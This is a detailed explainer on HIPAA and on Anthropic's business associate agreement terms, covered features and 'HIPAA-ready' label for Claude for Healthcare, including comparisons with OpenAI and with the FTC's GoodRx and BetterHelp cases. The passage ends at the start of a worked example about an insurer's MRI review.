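# HIPAA-readiness and data-use commitments of Claude for Healthcare

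## What is HIPAA, and what did Anthropic announce in January 2026?

Claude for Healthcare is a set of tools that helps hospitals, health insurers and health technology companies use Claude, the family of AI models from the US company Anthropic. Anthropic launched it on 11 January 2026, and at the same time gave individual subscribers a way to connect their medical records to Claude. The company described its products for organisations as "HIPAA-ready", referring to the US health privacy law, and said it does not train its models on users' health data.

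HIPAA imposes duties on certain organisations and does not cover all health information. A hospital that puts patient records into Claude must comply with HIPAA and needs a particular contract with Anthropic first. A person who connects her own records usually does so outside HIPAA, and depends on Anthropic's terms and other laws.

### Whom HIPAA binds

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a 1996 US law, but in everyday use "HIPAA" mostly means three rules: the Privacy Rule, the Security Rule and the Breach Notification Rule. The act gave Congress three years to pass a health privacy law and required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write regulations if it didn't. Congress missed the deadline, and HHS issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000 and the Security Rule in 2003. The Breach Notification Rule followed from a 2009 statute, the HITECH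 Act.

HIPAA's rules apply directly to covered entities: health plans, healthcare clearinghouses, and providers that bill electronically. According to HHS's summary of the Privacy Rule, health plans include private insurers, Medicare, Medicaid and most employer health plans, while clearinghouses convert billing data from one format to another. A provider of any size is covered if it sends insurance claims, eligibility checks or similar standard transactions electronically, but using email alone is not enough. A therapist who takes only cash and never files an electronic claim can therefore fall outside HIPAA. Car insurers and workers' compensation insurers also fall outside it, even though they handle medical details.

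Covered entities must safeguard protected health information (PHI). Information counts as PHI if it relates to a person's past, present or future health, to care, or to payment for care, and if it identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis for doing so. It also counts only if a covered entity or its contractor holds or transmits it, whether on a server, on paper or in speech.

De-identified information is not PHI, so HIPAA does not restrict its use. An organisation can de-identify records either by obtaining a formal determination from a qualified statistician or by removing eighteen types of identifier, from names and birth dates to device serial numbers and internet addresses. The second method is valid only if the organisation does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

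### What the three rules require

Under the Privacy Rule, a covered entity may use or disclose PHI only where the rule permits or requires it, or where the patient has authorized it in writing. Permitted uses include treatment, payment and "health care operations", which covers much of the work of running a hospital or insurer, such as audits, quality reviews and business planning. For example, a hospital does not need a patient's authorization to send records to an insurer to get a scan approved. The rule also permits uses and disclosures for twelve public-interest purposes, including public health reporting and some disclosures to courts and police.

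For most purposes other than treatment, though, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to share only the minimum necessary information, and it needs a specific justification for sharing a whole medical record. The rule also gives patients the right to obtain copies of their records, ask for corrections, and request a list of certain disclosures from the previous six years.

The Security Rule covers only electronic PHI. HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* groups its requirements into administrative safeguards (a risk analysis, staff training, a responsible official), physical safeguards (control over buildings, workstations and storage media) and technical safeguards (access controls, activity logs, identity checks, secure transmission). The rule lets each organisation choose the specific products and measures that are reasonable given its size, its systems, the cost and the risk.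 For some specifications, an organisation may adopt an alternative if it documents why the standard measure would not be reasonable. Two organisations can therefore both comply but have quite different levels of security.

In January 2025, HHS proposed replacing some of this discretion with fixed requirements, including encryption and multifactor authentication. Hospitals objected strongly, and regulators have since postponed final action by a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

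HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* treats any use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit as a breach, with a few exceptions for good-faith mistakes, unless the organisation can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, it must assess at least how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether that person viewed or acquired it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. After a breach, a covered entity must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. It must also notify HHS and, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, prominent news outlets there. A contractor that has a breach must notify the covered entity within the same time limit. Data encrypted to HHS's standard is exempt from these notification requirements.

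The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS, handles most enforcement. It investigates complaints, usually seeks voluntary compliance first, and can impose civil penalties, which ranged from $127 to $63,973 per violation on the 2022 scale. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. Someone who knowingly obtains or discloses identifiable health information in violation of the rule, with intent to sell it, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

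### One lab result, two legal positions

When a patient has a cholesterol test at a hospital, the result in the hospital's files is PHI. It is still PHI when the hospital passes it to its billing company, because that company is working for the hospital. The patient may then ask the hospital to send the result to a health app she has picked herself. According to HHS guidance on health apps, HIPAA no longer protects the app's copy if the app's developer is neither a covered entity nor a contractor to one, even though the copy has the same result and her name on it. The hospital's copy remains PHI.

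The hospital also generally cannot refuse to send the data. Under the guidance, it cannot refuse on the grounds that the app will share the data for research or stores it unencrypted. The guidance applies only to the extent that it is consistent with a 2020 federal court order on the right of access. If the app later has a breach, the hospital is not responsible under HIPAA.

If the hospital instead supplied the app, or had someone build it on the hospital's behalf, the developer is working for the hospital. The result then remains PHI in the app, and the hospital may be liable if the app discloses it improperly. Whether data in health software is PHI therefore depends on whom the software holds it for.

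HHS published changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026 that cut the time for answering a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15, with compliance due by 19 July 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). The changes also make transfers to personal health apps free, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026).

### When a software company becomes a business associate

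Under HIPAA, a contractor that handles PHI on behalf of a covered entity is a business associate. In its guidance on cloud computing, HHS applies the term to all kinds of online services, from plain storage to complete software systems. A company becomes a business associate when it creates, receives, maintains or transmits electronic PHI for a hospital or insurer, even if the data is encrypted and the company has no key. The exception for mere conduits, such as the postal service, covers only transmission, so a company that stores or processes the PHI it receives does not qualify.

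By this test, Anthropic is a business associate when a hospital's staff use Claude to work on patient records for the hospital. The same status applies to subcontractors further down the supply chain. If a start-up sells hospitals a note-taking tool that runs on Claude, and patient data reaches Anthropic through it, the start-up is the hospital's business associate, and Anthropic is one too, as the start-up's subcontractor.

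The parties must sign a business associate agreement (BAA) before any PHI is shared. A hospital that skips this step violates HIPAA even if no data leaks. OCR settled in 2016 with Oregon Health & Science University, which had stored data on more than 3,000 people with a cloud company without such an agreement. The software company still has duties under HIPAA without a contract, because those duties depend on what it does with the data. It has a defence if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that a customer was storing PHI with it, and if it corrects the violation within 30 days of when it knew or should have known.

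HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists ten things that a BAA must do:

1. Establish which uses and disclosures of PHI the business associate may or must make.
2. Rule out all others, except those that a law requires.
3. Require appropriate safeguards, including compliance with the Security Rule for electronic PHI.
4. Require the business associate to report any use or disclosure outside the contract, including breaches.
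5. Require it to make PHI available when patients ask for copies, corrections or a list of disclosures.
6. Hold it to the Privacy Rule wherever it carries out one of the covered entity's own duties under that rule.
7. Give HHS access to its internal practices, books and records on PHI.
8. Require it, when the contract ends, to return or destroy all PHI if feasible.
9. Bind any subcontractor with access to PHI to the same restrictions.
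10. Allow the covered entity to end the contract if the business associate violates a material term.

These terms are a minimum, and much is left to negotiation. The duty to return or destroy data arises when the contract ends, so the hospital and the company agree on how long the company keeps data before then. If the company cannot feasibly return or destroy the data, for instance because another law requires the company to keep it, the contract's protections must continue for as long as the company holds the data.

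HHS also advises the parties to specify whether the business associate may de-identify PHI. This matters because HIPAA places no limits on de-identified data. HIPAA also doesn't give customers a right to audit a cloud company's security, so a hospital that wants one has to negotiate for it. A BAA may not permit any use of PHI that the Privacy Rule would forbid to the hospital itself, with some exceptions for the business associate's own administration and for combining data from several clients.

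Since the HITECH Act, a business associate has been accountable to the government as well as to its customer. HHS can penalise it directly for failing to safeguard electronic PHI or for using PHI in ways that neither its contract nor the law allows.

### What Anthropic launched

Anthropic timed its announcement for the start of the JPMorgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026). A few days earlier, on 7 January, its main rival, OpenAI, had opened a waitlist for a consumer service that connects medical records and wellness apps to ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI, 2026). The next day, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for hospitals and offered a BAA with it (OpenAI, 2026).

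For organisations, Anthropic added three connectors, which let Claude read from other systems. The first reaches the coverage database of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which records what Medicare pays for nationally and in each region. The second looks up ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures on medical bills. The third searches the National Provider Identifier Registry, which hospitals and insurers use to check who a doctor or clinic is. These reference sources hold no patients' charts, and PHI enters when an organisation adds its own records.

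The launch also included two Agent Skills, packaged sets of instructions that Claude loads for a particular task. One helps developers work with FHIR, a standard for exchanging data between healthcare systems. The other is a sample for reviewing prior authorization requests, in which a provider asks an insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. In Anthropic's description of such a review, Claude pulls the coverage requirements from Medicare or the insurer's own policies, checks them against the patient's records, and proposes a decision with supporting material for the insurer's staff to review. Anthropic also suggested using Claude for appealing denied claims, sorting patients' messages by urgency, and drafting clinical notes.

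The launch did not include a new version of Claude. "These are not new models or even new products," Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency*. He described the launch as a coherent set of connectors. The same article, citing the company, listed models trained specifically for healthcare among the features. Kauderer-Abrams's account is more credible, since Anthropic's own announcement credited improvements in Claude's general abilities. The larger change for hospitals and insurers was that, according to executives who spoke to Fierce Healthcare, they could now use Claude for work involving PHI for the first time, on infrastructure the company called HIPAA-ready. "HIPAA-ready" is Anthropic's own label, not a legal status.

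Anthropic released the new connectors and Skills to all Claude subscribers, including individuals on the Pro and Max plans. Access to them therefore doesn't show whether a user has a BAA or which features a BAA covers.

The announcement also included features for consumers, though Kauderer-Abrams stressed that the company's focus was more on organisations. Pro and Max subscribers in the United States could connect two services in beta: HealthEx, a start-up that gathers a patient's records from different providers, and Function, which arranges lab tests and helps people interpret them. Links to Apple Health and Android's Health Connect, which hold fitness and other health data from phones and wearable devices, were to follow within days. Once connected, Claude could summarise a medical history, explain a test result in plain language or draft questions for an appointment.

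The cholesterol result from the hospital can also reach Claude this way, but in this case the patient has shared it herself and Anthropic is not working for the hospital. Anthropic told these users that they must opt in, can choose what to share and can disconnect at any time. It also pledged not to train models on their health data.

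## What does “HIPAA-ready” mean, and how does it differ from “HIPAA-compliant”?

Anthropic uses "HIPAA-ready" for products that it offers with a business associate agreement (BAA) and with settings meant to help a customer comply with HIPAA. The US government doesn't certify anyone as "HIPAA-compliant."

### No government certificate exists

HHS and its enforcement office, OCR, "do not certify any persons or products as 'HIPAA compliant,'" according to HHS's *What You Should Know About OCR HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance Materials*. HHS issued the warning after receiving reports that consultants and training companies were claiming its endorsement. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told businesses that only OCR can determine whether a company complies with HIPAA.

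The Security Rule requires each covered entity, such as a hospital, to evaluate periodically how well its security policies and procedures meet the rule. A hospital may do this itself or pay an outside firm, which may issue a certificate. HHS does not recognise these private certificates, according to its *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?*. A certified hospital keeps all its legal duties, and HHS can still find that it violated the rule. Since 2002, HHS has also rejected the idea that a software company can offer a certificate in place of a BAA, whether the company certifies itself or a third party does it.

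Most of what HIPAA requires is work that an organisation has to do, such as analysing risks, training staff and deciding who may see which records. Suppose two clinics buy the same version of Claude and sign the same BAA. One gives each employee a separate login, reviews the activity logs and keeps patient records out of features that the BAA doesn't cover. At the other, staff share a password and paste records into their personal accounts. The second clinic is violating HIPAA, even though it bought the same software. HIPAA Journal's *Is ChatGPT for Healthcare HIPAA Compliant?* likewise says that no technology is compliant by itself, because compliance depends on how an organisation deploys, configures and uses it.

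### What a vendor can truthfully claim

A vendor can truthfully say that it will sign a BAA, which features the BAA covers, how it encrypts data, and which outside auditors have examined its security. If it handles PHI for hospitals, HIPAA binds it directly as a business associate, so it can also say that it meets its own duties under the law. But such a statement is a self-assessment and "nothing more", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *“HIPAA Compliant” Is Not a Certification*. A vendor cannot truthfully say that the government has approved its product, or that a hospital will comply with HIPAA simply by buying it.

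Neither a SOC 2 report nor HITRUST certification replaces a hospital's own analysis of the risks in its particular setup. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor checks a company's controls against criteria the company selected, as Fisher Phillips points out. HITRUST, a private certification scheme, maps its requirements to HIPAA, but OCR does not endorse the certification.

The firm also warns that a signed BAA may offer little protection, because some AI vendors sign one while their standard terms of service give them broad rights to use customers' data. A hospital that relies on the vendor's label still carries the legal risk. If it repeats an unverified "HIPAA compliant" claim to its patients, it can face its own FTC case.

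One of Anthropic's help pages lists "HIPAA-ready configuration (BAA available)" under the heading "What Certifications has Anthropic obtained?", beside SOC 2 and two international standards, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for AI management. Outside assessors examine a company for those three, but "HIPAA-ready" is a label that nobody outside Anthropic awards. The entry's note that a BAA is available is more useful than the label.

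### Anthropic's wording and OpenAI's

*HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, Anthropic's fullest account of the label, describes an offering that combines a BAA with functions and safeguards "designed to support an organization's HIPAA compliance requirements". It is for hospitals, insurers and other organisations that HIPAA regulates, including their business associates. Customers on Team or individual plans cannot enable it. Anthropic also offers a HIPAA-ready version of its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

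A HIPAA-ready plan can include features that are unsuitable for patient records. Anthropic divides features into three groups: covered by the BAA, available but not covered, and disabled. It tells customers to put PHI only into covered features. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* lists Agent Skills as available but not covered, along with sending data to other companies through connectors. Skills and connectors were the tools that Anthropic added for healthcare in January. A hospital with a HIPAA-ready plan could therefore process PHI outside its BAA by using the sample Skill for prior authorization, one of the main attractions of the launch.

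Anthropic mostly reserves the word "compliant" for its customers. Its announcement refers to "HIPAA-compliant organizations" that can now use Claude. One sentence on its help page makes a stronger claim, that a checkmark shown after setup confirms the organisation can process PHI through Claude "in accordance with HIPAA". The checkmark can only confirm the settings, since Anthropic can't tell from them whether a hospital has trained its staff or analysed its risks.

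OpenAI used different wording in January, when it introduced its products for hospitals as "supporting their HIPAA compliance requirements". It also uses the label "HIPAA eligible", and its *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists six products that it offers with a BAA. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026), the hospital version turns off by default certain features that do not support customers' compliance.

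In practice, "HIPAA-ready" and "HIPAA eligible" mean much the same. Each company offers a contract and a restricted set of features and leaves the rest of the work to the customer. "Support" is a slightly more accurate term for this arrangement, because "ready" can suggest that the customer has nothing left to do.

Some news reports dropped the qualification. On the day of the launch, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Adds Features for Doctors, Patients in Health Push* (2026) described Anthropic's offering as "compliant" with HIPAA and said that hospitals, medical providers and consumers could use it "to field protected health data". No product can be compliant in that sense, and records that consumers connect themselves are usually not PHI once they reach Anthropic. Some reports on OpenAI made the same mistake, despite the company's careful choice of verb. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches healthcare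 product line, signs up major US hospitals* said that OpenAI was promising "HIPAA-compliant data handling", and Neowin's headline was *OpenAI launches HIPAA-compliant 'ChatGPT for Healthcare' powered by GPT-5 models*. Fierce Healthcare was more precise about Anthropic, writing of "HIPAA-ready infrastructure for enterprise customers".

### How Anthropic reworded its announcement

Bloomberg had some basis for including consumers, because Anthropic had included them itself. The opening of Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* (2026) has had two versions. At launch, Anthropic said its HIPAA-ready products were for "healthcare providers, payers, and consumers". That wording still appears in a repost on the Brazilian site Ubirata Online News.

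In the current version, Anthropic names providers, payers, and "health tech companies and startups" as the users of HIPAA-ready products. It then introduces, in a separate sentence, tools to help individuals understand their personal health data.

Reports from January confirm the earlier wording. Femtech Insider repeated it almost word for word, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Increases Healthcare Focus With New Claude Program* listed "providers, patients and payers". On 19 January, IT Brief UK's *Anthropic expands Claude AI tools for health & trials* (2026) still named consumers. These outlets all drew on the same announcement, so their reports are evidence of what it said but not independent evidence of what the product did.

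Anthropic's changelog dates the edit to 7 February 2026, nearly four weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it wanted to "clarify that HIPAA-ready products are specific to healthcare providers and payers". The new sentence is slightly broader because it also includes health technology companies. Those companies belong on the list when they handle PHI for a hospital or insurer, but a start-up that sells an app directly to patients is normally outside HIPAA.

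The original wording had by then spread beyond the news. *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health-Focused Version of Consumer LLMs* (2026), published by the health law firm Hooper Lundy three days after the launch, described Claude for Healthcare as a product that "blends enterprise and consumer tools in a unified platform" with HIPAA-ready infrastructure. If a specialist law firm could read the announcement that way, an ordinary subscriber could easily have concluded that HIPAA protected the records they connected.

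Anthropic's product page, *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, still leaves some room for this misunderstanding. It describes Claude as "built on HIPAA-ready infrastructure" and lists as data partners Function, HealthEx, Apple Health and Android Health Connect, the services through which individuals connect their own data. The page directs healthcare customers to the Enterprise plan and the developer platform, but it does not separate the services for individuals from the infrastructure claim.

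OpenAI's customers faced a similar problem with names, since ChatGPT Health is for consumers and ChatGPT for Healthcare is for hospitals. Robert Hart wrote in The Verge that numerous people he spoke to had confused the two (*Giving your healthcare info to a chatbot is, unsurprisingly, a terrible idea*). Of these, only ChatGPT for Healthcare is on OpenAI's list of products that come with a BAA.

### Do the critics' objections hold?

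In CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn’t have to follow the same privacy rules*, Sara Geoghegan, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, said that promising similar protections in terms of service is markedly different from being a regulated healthcare organisation. She said many companies that call themselves HIPAA compliant actually mean that HIPAA does not regulate them, so they "have no obligation".

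Carter Groome, chief executive of the healthcare risk consultancy First Health Advisory, suspected that the AI companies' security measures were only company policy. "They're not mandated by HIPAA," he said. He thought a company claiming to be "fully HIPAA compliant" was trying to give consumers "a false sense of trust".

CyberScoop acknowledged that Anthropic did not make that claim, but extended the criticism to "HIPAA ready". It reported legal experts' view that it is often unclear whether either phrase means more than a promise not to use health data irresponsibly.

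When an organisation has a business associate agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic is a business associate under HIPAA, so the HHS Office for Civil Rights can investigate and penalise it. MedCity News (2026) makes the same point about OpenAI. Groome and another expert told CyberScoop that the AI companies are almost certainly not covered entities. That is probably right, but business associates have duties under HIPAA too. The CyberScoop article discussed both ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, and Claude for Healthcare, which is mainly for organisations. Its experts' objections fit consumer use much better.

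Part of the criticism still applies to organisations, because the label doesn't show whether a particular hospital's use of Claude complies with HIPAA, or even whether the hospital has a BAA. A standard Enterprise plan has no BAA coverage until the organisation's designated account owner accepts the agreement and turns on the HIPAA setting.

The objections largely hold for consumers. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer them BAAs, probably because HIPAA doesn't apply, according to MedCity News. Anthropic might protect a subscriber's records as carefully as a hospital's, but HIPAA would not require it to, and OCR could not penalise it for failing. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told Hart that voluntary compliance therefore offers little comfort: "The value of HIPAA is that if you mess up, there's enforcement."

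Sharing records with ChatGPT Health removes HIPAA protection from the copy that OpenAI receives, but the hospital's copy remains PHI. Geoghegan overstated this in *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA*, a July 2026 article that EPIC republished in part, when she said that sharing records "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records". Companies outside HIPAA still have obligations under other laws, including the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

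### GoodRx and BetterHelp

The FTC has used that ban against companies that advertised HIPAA compliance to consumers. In February 2023 the government sued GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts and online medical visits. GoodRx had displayed a seal reading "HIPAA Secure: Patient Data Protected", although it was not a covered entity and never complied with HIPAA, according to the Department of Justice's *Digital Healthcare Platform Ordered to Pay Civil Penalties and Take Corrective Action*.

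The FTC alleged that GoodRx was meanwhile sharing users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook, Google and other companies. In August 2019, it compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease and blood pressure, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs to Facebook. It then used the matching profiles to show them health-related ads.

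GoodRx settled, so the government never had to prove these allegations at trial. The court order of 17 February 2023 banned the company from disclosing health information for advertising. It also imposed a $1.5 million penalty, under a separate FTC rule on health data breaches, for failing to notify users and others of the disclosures. The seal was only one of several alleged deceptions.

The FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service with more than 25,000 therapists, included a separate count for the company's claim about HIPAA. BetterHelp told new users that their answers to a detailed mental health questionnaire would stay private between them and their counsellor. It displayed a HIPAA seal near several seals from outside organisations, and its customer service staff told people that it was "HIPAA certified". No government agency or other third party had reviewed its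 practices for compliance with HIPAA, according to the FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023).

The complaint's eighth and last count alleged that BetterHelp had misrepresented this. The other counts mostly concerned its use of health information for advertising. The proposed order required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million to compensate consumers and to get an independent privacy assessment every two years for twenty years. It also prohibited the company from misrepresenting whether HIPAA covered it or whether it complied with HIPAA. BetterHelp said the settlement was "no admission of wrongdoing" and that it had never shared members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions with advertisers.

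Later that year, the FTC warned companies that "HIPAA Compliant", "HIPAA Secure" and similar claims may deceive people. The warning covered claims made to professionals as well as patients, and cited an earlier case against Henry Schein in which the customers were dentists. It singled out language that falsely suggests government approval.

"HIPAA-ready" is a more modest claim than GoodRx's or BetterHelp's. It does not assert that anyone has reviewed Anthropic's practices, and for organisations it comes with a contract they can read before accepting. The launch announcement came closer to those companies' claims because it also described the products consumers used as HIPAA-ready, although HIPAA did not require Anthropic to protect the records consumers connected.

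## How does a hospital or insurer bring Claude under a HIPAA agreement, and what is covered?

A hospital or insurer that wants to use Claude on patient records must accept Anthropic's business associate agreement (BAA), turn on a HIPAA setting, and use only the features the agreement covers with those records. Anthropic has changed the list of covered features several times since 2024, mostly by adding to it.

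### How the agreement changed from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Anthropic offered a business associate agreement (BAA) only for its API, and only to customers that qualified for zero data retention (ZDR), under which Anthropic does not store prompts and outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions. It reviewed each customer's intended use before agreeing to a BAA. The BAA excluded every chat product, including the Enterprise plan, so a hospital had to build or buy software that ran on Claude before its staff could use Claude on patient records.

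One customer has posted part of its contract from that period online. In it, Anthropic (2024) agreed to use PHI only to perform its duties under the contract, for its own administration, and to meet its legal responsibilities. It also agreed to use no more PHI than necessary, though it could rely on the customer's instructions to decide how much was necessary. The BAA prevailed if it conflicted with Anthropic's standard commercial terms, which lessens the problem Fisher Phillips described of standard terms undercutting a BAA.

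BAAs signed after 2 December 2025 could also cover the Enterprise plan, which gives an organisation's staff the Claude app. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the HIPAA-ready version of Enterprise to 12 January 2026, the day after the launch announcement. Older agreements did not expand automatically, so a hospital that signed one in mid-2025 is covered only for the API and needs a new BAA before its staff can put PHI into the app.

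Versions of the business associate agreement (BAA) accepted after 1 April 2026 cover more API features and give developers an alternative to ZDR. They can set up a HIPAA-ready API organisation ("organisation" is Anthropic's word for a customer account), in which Anthropic may store some data but applies safeguards such as encryption, access controls and audit logs. The older ZDR arrangement still qualifies, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*. One API organisation cannot use both arrangements, so a customer that needs both must set up two organisations.

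In April, Anthropic was still reviewing each customer's use before providing a BAA. On 14 July, it began letting Enterprise and API customers accept the BAA themselves. It had sold Enterprise plans on its website since February, so a small clinic could now usually buy the plan and accept the BAA without speaking to anyone at Anthropic.

The newest change expands the BAA's coverage of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Cowork, which carries out longer tasks using the files on a person's computer. In April, the BAA covered Claude Code only with ZDR. *Before You Put PHI Into Claude* (Spencer, 2026) reports that Cowork was still outside the BAA in August. By December, the BAA could cover both products without ZDR when they ran on a staff member's own computer.

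Anthropic listed Agent Skills as covered in April, but by July its detailed rules for customers excluded them from the BAA, according to Steinlin in *Claude's HIPAA BAA and what it doesn't cover*. They are still excluded.

### Who can accept the agreement, and how

For the Claude app, Anthropic offers a business associate agreement (BAA) only on Enterprise plans, not on Team or individual plans. Schools and districts on Claude for Teachers can't get one either, because their contracts follow student privacy rules instead. Within an eligible organisation, only the Primary Owner, who has ultimate control of the account, can accept the BAA. Other owners and administrators can't accept it on the Primary Owner's behalf.

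The Primary Owner opens the organisation's data and privacy settings and downloads the BAA and an Implementation Guide, which lists the status of every feature and the customer's duties. Clicking "Accept and enable HIPAA" both accepts the BAA and turns on the HIPAA setting, with no separate document to sign.

The customer cannot change the terms of this standard BAA. After enabling HIPAA, it cannot undo that choice from its settings, and some of its other settings return to their defaults. Spencer therefore advises hospitals that want different terms to negotiate with Anthropic before anyone accepts the BAA. The BAA covers only the organisation that accepted it, so a health system with separate Claude accounts for its hospitals and its insurance business needs to enrol each account.

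Claude Code and Cowork require another step, which Anthropic calls the HIPAA configuration. The Primary Owner applies it after enabling HIPAA and cannot remove it later. It brings both products under the BAA when they run on a member's own computer, and turns off the versions that run in the cloud. Anthropic offers the configuration only to customers with an account team, so a clinic that bought its plan online may not be able to get it. Without it, the BAA does not cover Cowork, and covers Claude Code only with ZDR, which Anthropic reserves for "qualified accounts".

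Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar process for developers. An administrator with the right permission accepts the standard BAA in the Console, the control panel for the API, and the restrictions take effect immediately and permanently. Customers that need a negotiated BAA go through the sales team. Anthropic's help page about BAAs instead tells API customers to sign the agreement and then ask the company to turn access on. That instruction is probably out of date, since the July release notes say that API customers can enrol themselves.

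### What the customer agrees to

Anthropic restricts access to the Implementation Guide, but Josh Spencer and Mat Steinlin have published reviews of the version dated 16 July 2026. Spencer works for Bastion Intelligence, which sells a healthcare assistant called BastionGPT, and Steinlin works for Aptible, which sells a service that passes requests to Claude and other models. Both products are alternatives to a direct contract with Anthropic, so the reviewers have a commercial reason to stress the burdens on customers, but their accounts of the main terms agree.

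The BAA requires the customer to follow the guide. According to Spencer, the customer also warrants that anything it submits contrary to the guide is not PHI. If a hospital clerk pastes a patient's record into a feature that the BAA doesn't cover, the hospital has broken its warranty, and Anthropic can argue that it owed no contractual duty to protect the record. The record is still PHI, as Spencer acknowledges, because a contract can't change what HIPAA protects. HHS also bases a software company's duties on what it does with the data. The warranty would therefore help Anthropic more in a dispute with the hospital than in a government investigation.

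The customer must follow the guide as Anthropic updates it, and Spencer found nothing in either document that obliges Anthropic to announce changes. A feature could lose BAA coverage while a hospital is using it. The change to Agent Skills shows that this is a practical concern, so a hospital needs someone to check the guide regularly.

Staff may put PHI in chats, attachments and project names, but not in user profiles, workspace names, Skill names, billing fields or requests to Anthropic's support team.

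Customers also may not use Claude to communicate with patients, their families, health plan members or employers. Steinlin reads the guide as prohibiting diagnosis and treatment, while Spencer points out that its wording is "should not", which he takes as a caution. Steinlin notes that HIPAA doesn't require these restrictions and thinks they protect Anthropic against claims resembling malpractice suits. That is plausible, since HIPAA governs how health information is handled, not the quality of medical advice.

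A customer that uses Claude for charting, billing, coding, claims work or clinical research must test Claude's accuracy on the customer's own tasks, confirm that the use is lawful, and make sure that the people doing the work have the training and any licence they need. Anthropic promoted Claude for several of these tasks at launch.

Anthropic must report a breach promptly and within ten business days of discovering it, according to Spencer. HIPAA allows up to 60 days. When the contract ends, the customer has 30 days to export its data. The BAA gives the customer no right to audit Anthropic. Customers must keep their own copies of everything they send, because Anthropic does not maintain patients' official records for them.

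### Buying Claude through a cloud provider

Many hospitals already rent computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google and can buy Claude through them. The contract they need depends on the provider.

Anthropic's BAA extends to Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models. The customer needs the BAA with Anthropic and must ask its Anthropic account team to enable HIPAA settings on its Microsoft subscription. Anthropic says some features are missing there, including the Compliance API, which lets an organisation review its staff's activity.

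Anthropic's BAA does not apply to Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform. A hospital that uses PHI there needs a BAA with Amazon or Google and has to check which features that agreement covers. Amazon customers can also buy a similarly named product, Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic processes the data for that product itself but offers no HIPAA-ready version of it.

Organisations can also run Anthropic's desktop app through one of these providers. Anthropic designed this option for customers that legally or contractually can't send data through its own products. The app still includes chat, Cowork and Claude Code, but the customer's chosen provider runs the model and bills for it. Two insurers could therefore use much the same app under different contracts.

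### Which features the BAA covers

Anthropic's help page sorts features into three classes. The table shows the main ones on an Enterprise plan with HIPAA enabled.

| Class | Can staff use it with PHI? | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Chat, including web search, voice and the longer searches called Research; classic projects, which group related chats; creating files and running code without network access. With the HIPAA configuration: Claude Code and Cowork on a member's own computer |
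| Available but not covered | No | Agent Skills; sending data to third parties through connectors, Enterprise Search or the Claude in Chrome browser extension; Claude Code extensions for the code editors VS Code and JetBrains |
| Disabled | No, because nobody can use it | Moving files through connectors; Claude Slides; Claude Docs. With the HIPAA configuration: Cowork and Claude Code in the cloud |

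The middle category is the hardest to manage, because its features can work normally even though the BAA does not cover them. Anthropic turns some of them off by default, such as Agent Skills, which stay off after an organisation enables HIPAA until an owner turns them on. Others are available without that step. Programmers at an organisation that has applied the HIPAA configuration can use the VS Code extension straight away, and Anthropic tells owners to warn them not to use it with PHI.

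Connectors and Agent Skills, the main new features of the January launch, are both in the middle category. The BAA does not cover Skills, but for connectors in chat, Anthropic excludes only "sending data to 3rd parties". If Claude retrieves a document through a connector, the BAA does not cover the outgoing request. The retrieved document enters a chat, which the BAA covers, so the agreement appears to apply to Anthropic's handling of it there.

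The exclusions matter less for launch tools that can be used without real patient data. Staff can search the three launch connectors' public reference sources without mentioning a patient, and programmers can test software built with the FHIR Skill on invented records. The exclusions matter more for the prior authorization Skill, which checks a particular patient's records, and for connectors that hospitals or insurers add to reach their own record systems.

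A HIPAA-ready API organisation has stricter controls, which block most features outside the BAA and return an error when a request uses one. The blocked features include Agent Skills and batch processing, which lets developers submit many requests at once. An insurer that wants Claude to work through thousands of claims overnight therefore has to send them individually. Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about connectors. The API documentation lists its built-in connector feature as ineligible, which normally means that the API blocks it, while the help page describes external connections as available but not covered. Either way, the BAA does not cover data sent through connectors to third parties.

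### One request for a scan

Suppose a nurse at an insurer is reviewing a doctor's request for a lower-back MRI for a 70-year-old woman in the insurer's Medicare plan. The insurer has a Claude Enterprise plan and has accepted the BAA, but it has not applied the HIPAA configuration.

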